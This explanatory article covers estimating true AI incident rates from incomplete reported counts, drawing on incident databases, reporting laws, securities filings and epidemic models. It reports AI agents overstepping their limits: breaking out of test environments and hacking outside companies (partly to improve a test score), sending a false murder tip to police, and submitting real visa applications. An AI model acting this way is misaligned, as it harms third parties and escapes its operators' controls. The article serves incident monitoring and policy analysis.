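# Estimating true AI incident rates from reported counts, and how public trust in those counts affects developers

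## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist and a court filing that cites cases a chatbot made up. Regulators and the public see only a reported count, which is the number of incidents in whatever record they consult. An event enters that record only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. The true incidence, meaning the number of incidents that happened in a period whether or not anyone recorded them, is almost certainly larger, by an unknown factor. Epidemiologists face a similar gap between recorded cases of a disease and actual infections. They also have to account for people reacting to the published number in ways that change the next one.

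A few laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes these duties as narrow and fragmented. Most of the incidents the public can count therefore come from press reports.

### Two databases and their entries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses as well as actual harm. Two large public databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents. For the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, they do. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, instruct its editors to include any event in which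 an AI system played an important part in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* limits "incidents" to events that led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm as "hazards". So a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is an incident for the AIID and, on the OECD's wording, a hazard for AIM. If the robot had detected the fault and shut itself down, the AIID's editors would usually leave the event out.

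Volunteers and specialists submit news stories, court filings and official notices to the AIID, and editors decide which to include. A submission has to describe a specific event in which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors exclude routine outages, benchmark failures and general criticism of a product. They record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. When a second newspaper covers an event, or a victim sues over it, editors add the new document to the existing entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the collection when it held more than 3,000 documents on some 750 incidents.

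AIM is automated. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event, and passes on the events that touch on AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, working first from a summary and then from the individual articles. About 1,000 events a day go through the filter. The OECD says this produces an average of around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and thirty in another. AIM counts a wide range of events. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as incidents both Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs in an AI-related outsourcing deal and a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which proved recoverable. It listed as a hazard a German official's forecast that AI might cost the country 800,000 jobs over fifteen years.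 The AIID would not include the forecast because its editors exclude speculation.

Both records have grown quickly. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. AIM's monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

Totals for past years also change, because the AIID's editors keep adding old events. They created 148 new entries between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), compared with 108 listed in the roundup for the previous November to January (Atherton, 2026). One of the 148 is an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. About fifteen others concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton came across manipulated election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases.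 Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. By mid-November, the numbering on the AIID's home page had reached 1,828.

Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. One AIID entry covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, while another covers one woman in Guelph, Ontario, who lost $14,000 to a deepfake. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families over a period with no clear beginning or end. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as a single incident or as a separate incident for each family.

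Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM returned 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the issue. The duplicates arise partly because AIM collects articles for only four days after an event, so it is likely to record a later story about the same event as a new one. The AIID returned twelve entries for the same year, which the researchers estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few entries summarised behaviour across whole platforms. Some harm has no entry at all. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which grades AIID entries by severity, does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

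### From uses to reports

Suppose that everyone has agreed on a definition and that each entry stands for exactly one incident. The count still depends on three separate quantities. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The incident rate is true incidence divided by exposure, or how often a given amount of use goes wrong. The detection rate, written *p*, is the share of true incidents that end up in the reported count after every stage at which they can be lost. Multiplying the three gives

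**expected reported count = exposure × incident rate × detection rate**

If people use an AI product ten million times in a year, with one incident per 10,000 uses, there will be 1,000 incidents. If 10% of them are recorded, the expected count is 100. The actual count will vary by chance, but if incidents happen independently, it will usually be between 80 and 120. If the count is 200 the following year, chance will not explain the increase, but a doubling of any one of three quantities could: the number of uses, the incident rate per use, or the share of incidents recorded.

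| What changed | Uses | Incident rate | True incidents | Detection rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Danger doubled | 10 million | 2 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Detection doubled | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

A regulator who reads only the last column cannot tell the three explanations apart, and each calls for a different response. If use has doubled, the product is as safe as before but twice as many people are getting hurt, so the regulator has to ask whether that much use is acceptable and whether there is enough help for victims. If the product has become twice as dangerous, someone needs to find and fix the fault, or withdraw the product until it is fixed. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar distinction between measures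 that control deployment or access and measures aimed at the mechanism of harm. If detection has doubled, there are still 1,000 incidents, but the regulator learns of more of them. Punishing the developer for the rise would encourage the whole industry to report less.

In practice, the number of uses, the incident rate per use and the share of incidents detected all change together, sometimes in opposite directions. Forty million uses at one incident per 20,000 produce 2,000 incidents and, at 10% detection, 200 reports. The count has doubled from 100, although the incident rate has halved from one per 10,000 uses.

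If the detection rate *p* is the same in both years, it cancels when one year's count is divided by the other's, so the growth in reports equals the growth in true incidents even though nobody knows *p*. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than absolute figures. But *p* has probably changed. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton says that the rise in AIID entries partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

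The detection rate can also change when reporting habits stay the same, because it averages over kinds of incident that differ enormously in visibility. If 90% of 100 car crashes and 1% of 1,000 harmful chatbot conversations are recorded, there are 90 plus 10, or 100, reports for 1,100 incidents. If the number of harmful conversations then doubles, there are 110 reports for 2,100 incidents, so the count rises by 10% while true incidence rises by 91%.

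### The denominator problem

Counts of AI incidents are nearly always reported without the denominator needed to calculate a rate, which in the terms above is exposure. Fifty people falling ill after eating out is a high rate if a hundred people ate out that night, but a very low one if a million did. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field.

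Self-driving cars are the exception. Companies and regulators know how many miles the cars cover, and American rules require companies to report crashes, so anyone can compare crashes per million miles between firms and years. Hiring is more typical. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but no one knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers do not have to disclose it and vendors do not publish volumes. For deepfakes, even the unit to count is unclear. It could be synthetic files, people who see them, or settings in which one could do damage.

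Medicine has good records but no agreed denominator for AI incident rates. Santoro sets out several candidates: every output an AI model generates, every clinical decision in which a doctor responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is running. Suppose a hospital traces ten injuries to AI in a year with 200,000 model outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 encounters. The incident rate is then one in 20,000, one in 500 or one in 100. All three rates are correct, but a vendor and a patients' lawyer would choose different ones.

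The OECD charts AIM's incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, a makeshift denominator, and notes that this share has fallen. Dividing by the volume of news accounts for the general growth of AI journalism but not for how much people use AI, and the share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI investment. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses proportions of coverage, which are evidence about the visibility of risks, to compare how attention shifts among fourteen themes.

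Dividing a count of reports by exposure gives the incident rate multiplied by the detection rate, *p*. In the worked example, 100 reports from ten million uses come to one per 100,000, which makes the product look ten times safer than it is. To recover the incident rate, a regulator also needs an estimate of *p*, which measuring use more carefully will not provide.

### Why the count changes what it counts

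Published counts influence perceived incidence, which is how common the public believes AI incidents are. The strength of that influence depends on trust, the weight people give the published count when they form their view and act on it. When perceived incidence rises, customers, journalists and legislators put pressure on developers. Developers may respond by making their systems safer, which lowers the incident rate. They may also change what share of incidents is recorded, for instance by opening a complaints channel or settling cases on confidential terms, which changes the detection rate. Both responses affect the next count, and their effects are hard to tell apart. A fall from 100 reports to 50 could mean half as many injuries or half as much disclosure. A developer that halves its incident rate while quadrupling its detection rate will see its count double. If the public reads that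 as a sign of danger, the developer will face more pressure even though its systems have become safer.

Epidemiology is a natural source of tools because its practitioners have studied both how to estimate true rates from incomplete counts and how people respond to those counts. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI systems, like pathogens, meet populations of unknown size, that exposure is hard to measure directly, and that reporting is incomplete and uneven. Following epidemiological practice, they use a standard case definition and estimate exposure separately from the rate of harm. Simon Mylius, an MIT researcher and co-author of the paper, told Booth that the project adapts disease-surveillance techniques to noisy media reports. In some epidemic models, people also cut back on risky contact when recorded cases rise. The detection rate then affects the course of the epidemic as well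 as its measurement, because people who see only a tenth of the infections respond as if the danger were a tenth of its actual size.

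## Why do AI incidents go unreported?

An AI incident reaches the public record only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI, judges it reportable and reports it, and if whoever receives the report then publishes it. Some incidents drop out at each stage. If each stage's rate is a share of the incidents that reached that stage, the detection rate *p* is the product of all five:

**p = share noticed × share attributed to AI × share judged reportable × share reported × share published**

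The rates in the following example are invented.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Incidents left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 50% | 500 |
| Attributed to AI | 60% | 300 |
| Judged reportable | 40% | 120 |
| Reported | 70% | 84 |
| Published | 50% | 42 |

Here *p* is 4.2%, although no single rate is below 40%. Even if every stage let through 80% of incidents, the five together would lose about two-thirds of them. Because the rates multiply, any one reform can achieve only so much. If a legislature set fines so high that companies reported everything they judged reportable, the fourth rate would rise from 70% to 100% and the public count from 42 to 60, but 940 incidents would still be missing, including 500 that nobody noticed.

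An incident may become public by more than one route. If a journalist independently uncovers 5% of incidents, and 4.2% come out through the stages above, about 9% become public. For the most advanced AI systems, the informal routes have recently mattered most. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of a series of break-ins by AI agents only from independent researchers, AI firms, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then.

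### Noticing an incident and tracing it to AI

Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI developer Anthropic, submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. The model was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it had seen someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the department's system flagged the tip as spam and homicide investigators never saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission ten weeks later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay unacceptable.

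The police had the tip all along, but it was worded as if it came from a human witness. A detective who found that it led nowhere would probably have attributed it to a crank or a faulty memory. Only Anthropic, which had the logs, could trace it to an AI model.

The US State Department was in a similar position. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing sent the department one visa application in May and 19 in August through its public web form. Anthropic found the applications in late September and contacted the department on October 8. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and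 said nobody had compromised its systems.

Developers can also overlook incidents in their own logs. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases it found in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January.

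Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing of similar or worse severity. This is moderately reassuring, because a search with only an even chance of catching each break-in would catch all four just one time in sixteen. But four cases are a small test, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it set up the search. Anthropic discovered the police tip nineteen days after publishing this result. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because the company considers the form submissions much less severe than the break-ins, but a search for break-ins is weak evidence of how many milder incidents remain in the logs.

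Logs are useful only if someone keeps and reads them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asked for a second time whether anyone had seen unusual activity in the test environments before July 23. The office also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and whose job it was to review them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, which leaves the developer with no logs of its use. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including both the businesses that train such models and those that deploy them.

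### Deciding what is reportable

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) describes the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. Yet California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

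The wording of SB 53 makes that conclusion easier to understand. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
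- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach is not known to have hurt anyone, and the known damage was far from catastrophic. Only the fourth definition could plausibly cover the breach. To apply that definition, a regulator would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely escaped from the test environment, and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

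GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, so the same event was reported to one government but fell below another's threshold. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing an earlier, broader bill. California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and later served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state therefore sought information about the breach without a mandatory incident report.

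The threshold a legislature sets for reporting can greatly change the count. Unnamed sources told Mills in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps. Few of these would count as AI incidents. Some were failed attempts to get around safeguards, others came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, and most are not known to have hurt anyone. A law that required companies to report only injuries would cover almost none of these cases, while one that covered every attempted escape from a test environment could produce thousands of reports from a single company.

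### Who must report what

The main rules for developers of advanced or high-risk AI differ in whom they cover and how quickly they require a report. The table shows these rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
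| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Authorities in the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
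| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Developers of advanced AI agents, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | Three federal agencies | No binding deadline |

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 applies to the largest general-purpose models, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher.

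Article 73 covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the underlying rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

US federal policy is less settled. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force said that companies must report incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. About a week later, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance.

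According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not qualify if the main cause was an outsider manipulating the agent, for instance by planting hidden instructions on a web page. A control near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

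The visa applications fit the definition well, because the model left its practice environment for a live government website. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic's instructions, which ABC News quotes, barred Claude from opening or logging into accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to fill in and send forms. A company could argue that the model broke no rule, and so compromised no control, when it sent false evidence to a murder inquiry. An escape from a test environment that harms nobody could also be a control incident without being an AI incident. Adding the federal agencies' reports to the AI Incident Database's total would therefore combine counts of different things.

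Deadlines in these laws generally run from when the developer learns of an incident, so they do little about incidents that nobody has noticed. If the police tip had been reportable, the nine days Anthropic took to notify the police would have been within California's 15-day limit but over New York's 72-hour limit. Neither limit would have shortened the ten weeks it took Anthropic to discover the tip.

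Reports to regulators also may not reach the public. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Its Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. A stricter law could therefore greatly increase the number of incidents regulators know about without changing the public count much.

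Developers' disclosures can leave out details too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved in the form submissions and other cases, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic had notified the White House and each government agency concerned. Readers learned which police force received the false tip because Philadelphia officials spoke about it publicly.

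### What companies tell investors

Outsiders can use securities filings to compare known incidents with what companies chose or had to disclose. Listed American companies must tell investors about matters a reasonable investor would consider important, and anyone can read their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 AIID entries for incidents between 2019 and 2026 to 21 listed American companies. Many of the rest were hard to attribute. 398 entries named only individuals or generic actors such as unknown scammers, and in another 400 the researchers could not identify the organisation with enough confidence. A further 243 involved private companies.

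For each of the 307 incidents, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following twelve months. Under their original coding, the results were:

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself, in identifiable form | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
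| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language matched either the technology or the type of harm, but not both. It matched both in the other 84. A company might warn investors about chatbots, for example, without mentioning the kind of injury its chatbot had allegedly caused.

The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at its robotaxi company, Cruise. The filings did not mention any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, or any legal consequences of these incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more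 often than minor ones, but with only seven disclosures to analyse, they had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a fivefold difference.

The finding that disclosure was rare is better supported. The researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed. When they excluded the five companies with the most incidents, among them Alphabet and Meta, 92.5% of the remaining incidents were still undisclosed.

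The 1.3% figure measures the share of publicly known AI incidents that appeared in company disclosures meant for financially important events. It would be wrong to use it as the detection rate for AI incidents, because all 307 incidents were already in a public database and the study cannot show how many never became public. Nor does the study show that any company broke the law. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period, and many of the incidents would have been too small to matter to investors. A chatbot's mistake, for example, can seriously harm a user without affecting Alphabet's profits. Some companies may also have discussed incidents in press releases or earnings calls, which the study did not search.

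Legal risk gives companies another reason to say little. A candid report of what failed and when engineers knew would help other developers prevent a repeat, but Hoefer observes that it could be just as useful to someone suing the company.

### Duplicates and false entries

Public records also contain entries that should not be there. Allowing for them adds a term to the earlier equation:

**expected reported count = exposure × incident rate × detection rate + false and duplicate entries**

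Suppose the record in the five-stage example contains the 42 genuine incidents plus 18 duplicates and false entries, for a published count of 60. A regulator who somehow knew that *p* was 4.2% and divided 60 by it would estimate 1,429 incidents, when the true number is 1,000. To get the right number, the regulator has to remove the 18 bad entries before correcting for missing incidents.

Incident databases can contain many duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, reduced 77 AIM entries on chatbots and self-harm to three cases. Duplication is probably worst for the incidents that get the most coverage, so a single notorious case can look like a trend.

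Incident counts also depend on how editors divide reports that cover several events. Anthropic's October report lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one category of behaviour. An editor could record one incident for the whole category, two incidents (one for the visa applications and one for the police tip), or 21 for the individual submissions. Editors face the same choice when a news story gathers several old cases to illustrate a wider problem, and they also risk counting cases they have already recorded.

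In other entries, nobody has established that AI played a part. The OECD's monitor (AIM) classified an outage that disrupted governments and businesses as an AI incident, although the company denied that AI had caused it. The AI-generated justification was that the outage had affected an AI system that was part of the disrupted services. On that reasoning, a power cut at a data centre could count as an AI incident. AIM also recorded a hazard based on an article that warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks without describing any particular attack, so anyone who adds AIM's incidents and hazards together will count warnings as well as events.

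The AIID's human editors also accept unproven allegations, and a company's role in an incident can be unclear. Of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched to listed companies, 14 involved a company that had only hosted someone else's content or activity, and eight only mentioned the company. A second researcher independently matched 80 incidents, chosen to include the difficult ones, and picked the same company as the first researcher 82.5% of the time. They disagreed only on entries that named more than one possible company.

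False entries do not compensate for missing ones, even when the total is correct. A database that wrongly includes ten outages and omits ten cases of discrimination has the right number of entries, but it would lead a regulator to worry about the wrong problem.

### The harms most likely to be missed

A robotaxi crash is relatively likely to be reported because it usually has witnesses, the vehicle belongs to an identifiable company, and American rules require a report. Most other AI harms lack at least one of these features.

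People often do not know when software has discriminated against them. An applicant rejected by a screening program may receive the same email as one rejected by a recruiter, and would need to see many other applicants' results to detect a pattern. Such cases tend to drop out at the first two stages, before anyone considers whether to report them. Gradual harms, such as the displacement of workers, involve no single event to notice.

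Everyday chatbot errors usually go unreported because the harm is too small to meet a legal threshold or interest a newspaper, even when the user realises that the advice was wrong and knows it came from AI. Even if a million people each lose an hour to such errors, there may be no reports.

Almost nobody outside an AI company can see the incidents that happen inside it. The police tip and the visa applications reached outsiders' computers, but the outsiders did not know they were dealing with AI. When an agent misbehaves entirely within its developer's network, nobody else can notice.

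The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users do with it. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A victim of such a worm might find the damage but not the model, and would then report an ordinary cyberattack.

Harms drop out of the record at different stages, so they need different remedies. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source, which would help people notice incidents and attribute them. It would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Finally, it suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. That protection might have brought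 the police tip to light a few days sooner, but it wouldn't help the rejected job applicant, whose case never reaches anyone able to report it.

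## How do epidemic models treat undetected cases and public response?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many infected people had no symptoms, could not get a test or received a false negative, so published case numbers included only some infections. People still used these numbers to decide whether to see friends or wear a mask, and their decisions affected how many cases appeared in the following weeks.

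Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2025), in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, cite a review in which only 38% of epidemic models tried to account for human behaviour. Their own model includes both behaviour and undetected infections, which are similar to the two main difficulties with AI incident counts.

### The basic model

The starting point is the susceptible-infectious-removed (SIR) model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who can pass it on, and people who have recovered with immunity or died. On any day, a susceptible person's probability of infection is

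**1 − exp(−β × I/N)**

Here *I* is the number of infectious people, *N* is the population, and β is the transmission rate, which combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting is to spread the disease. When only a small share of the population is infectious, a susceptible person's daily chance of infection is very close to β × I/N. If β is 0.6 and 1,000 people in a city of a million are infectious, each susceptible person has about a 0.06% chance of infection that day, and the city has about 600 new infections.

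If people stay infectious for five days, each infects about three others. This average is the reproduction number, *R*. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when *R* is below 1. In the basic model β never changes, so *R* falls only as fewer people are left to infect. Real epidemics often start to shrink much sooner than the model predicts, because people avoid one another or governments close schools.

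### Undetected cases and public alarm

Ward and colleagues divide each day's new infections into detected and undetected. People with undetected infections still infect others. Every infection has the same probability of detection, *p*, so the number of reported cases follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. If there are 1,200 new infections and *p* is 25%, the expected number of reported cases is 300, and the actual number will usually be between 270 and 330.

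The model also lets the public respond. An alarm function converts recent reported cases into *a*, the proportion by which people's caution reduces transmission, and the transmission rate becomes β × (1 − a). If a is 0, people behave as normal. If a is 1, transmission stops. When people respond only to cases, the function is

**a = 1 − (1 − C/N)^(1/k)**

*C* is the average number of cases reported per day over a recent period, such as the past 30 days. The public responds more strongly when *k* is smaller.

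Suppose N is 1,000,000 and k is 0.0005, a value from a demonstration in an earlier paper by Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2022), *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic*, so 1/k is 2,000. If the authorities report 300 cases a day, C/N is 0.0003, and 0.9997 to the power of 2,000 is about 0.55, so a is about 0.45. If they detect half as many of the same infections, a falls to about 0.26.

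| Detection rate | True infections per day | Reported cases per day | Alarm (a) | R, if it would otherwise be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,200 | 300 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 12.5% | 1,200 | 150 | 0.26 | 2.2 |

The danger is the same in both rows, but the epidemic grows faster in the second because people see fewer cases and take less care.

In this example, the epidemic stops growing when the alarm reaches two-thirds, because R is then 1. The alarm reaches that level at about 550 reported cases a day, whatever the detection rate. Those 550 cases represent about 2,200 infections a day if 25% are detected, and about 4,400 if 12.5% are. Reported cases would therefore level off at the same number in two cities with these detection rates, even though one had twice as many infections.

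This calculation ignores immunity and delays. In 2022 simulations by Ward and colleagues, cases swung between levels that caused high and low alarm when alarm depended on the previous day's cases. When it depended on a 14-day or 30-day average, the waves were larger and further apart.

In the alarm function, missing cases always make people less careful, but other assumptions about behaviour can give a different result. In *asymptomatic individuals can increase the final epidemic size under adaptive human behavior*, people choose their behaviour by looking ahead over a fixed period, and misjudging the risk from people without symptoms can either increase or reduce total infections.

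In the 2022 paper, this formula for the alarm function fitted New York City's first COVID-19 wave worse than four alternatives, although much better than a model with no alarm, and it did not give stable estimates for the second wave. Ward and colleagues kept it in 2025 because more complex formulas can be harder to estimate.

The researchers infer alarm from the course of the epidemic rather than from data on what people did. Their estimate therefore includes anything that reduces transmission as cases rise, such as a lockdown. Estimated alarm can also rise with a case count that nobody had published. In a 1995 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the best-fitting alarm function jumped after about 100 cases. The outbreak reached that point on May 2, but doctors did not identify the disease as Ebola until May 9. People could not have been reacting to published Ebola figures,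 though they may have reacted to the illness and deaths around them.

### Tests on simulated epidemics

People may respond to deaths as well as cases. The 2025 model therefore tracks hospital admissions and deaths, and replaces C in the alarm function with a weighted sum, αC + (1 − α)D, where D is average daily deaths. People respond only to cases if α is 1 and only to deaths if α is 0.

Ward and colleagues simulated 40-day epidemics in a population of a million, with five initial infections and a detection rate of 25%. They ran 50 epidemics for each value of α (0.85, 0.5 and 0.15). They then fitted several models to the results and checked how well each recovered the true values. Some of these models left out the alarm, the response to deaths or the undetected infections.

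Leaving out the alarm distorted the results most. Without it, a single transmission rate has to fit both a short rise and a long decline in cases, so the estimate of R stays close to 1 throughout. When the researchers used such models to simulate new epidemics, fewer than ten people caught the disease on average.

Leaving out the undetected infections barely affected the estimates of R, but it inflated the estimated risk of going to hospital. The number of hospital patients was known, so a model that ignored three-quarters of infections had to assign each remaining infection a higher chance of leading to hospital. The same mistake can occur with AI incidents. If severe incidents are more likely to be reported, dividing deaths by reported incidents will make the average incident look deadlier than it is.

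R was also easy to estimate because the simulated epidemics infected only a small share of the population. If 10% of people had a reported infection and only 25% of infections were detected, about 40% of people would have been infected, and the shortage of susceptible people would slow the epidemic considerably. A researcher whose model left out undetected infections would attribute much of that slowdown to public caution.

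α was hardest for the models to estimate when its true value was 0.5, which Ward and colleagues describe as giving cases and deaths equal importance. With 300 cases and six deaths a day, equal weights give 150 plus 3, so cases supply 98% of the total. People in that scenario respond almost entirely to cases, much as they do when α is 0.85, which may explain why the models had difficulty estimating it.

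### Miami and Montréal

Ward and colleagues then applied the model to the first two COVID-19 waves in Miami-Dade County and Montréal, using six to ten weeks of data from each wave.

| City and wave, 2020 | Assumed detection rate | Estimated α | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, first | 12% | 0.88 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| Miami, second | 34% | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Montréal, first | 25% | 0.94 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
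| Montréal, second | 40% | 0.46 | 0.02 to 0.97 |

In the first wave, the model attributes most of the response in both cities to cases. It estimates that alarm reduced transmission by almost 70% within six weeks in Miami and by about 50% within eight weeks in Montréal. R started between 2 and 3 in both cities and fell sharply, whereas models without an alarm estimated a constant R of 1.1 to 1.2. In Montréal's second wave there were too few deaths to tell what people were responding to.

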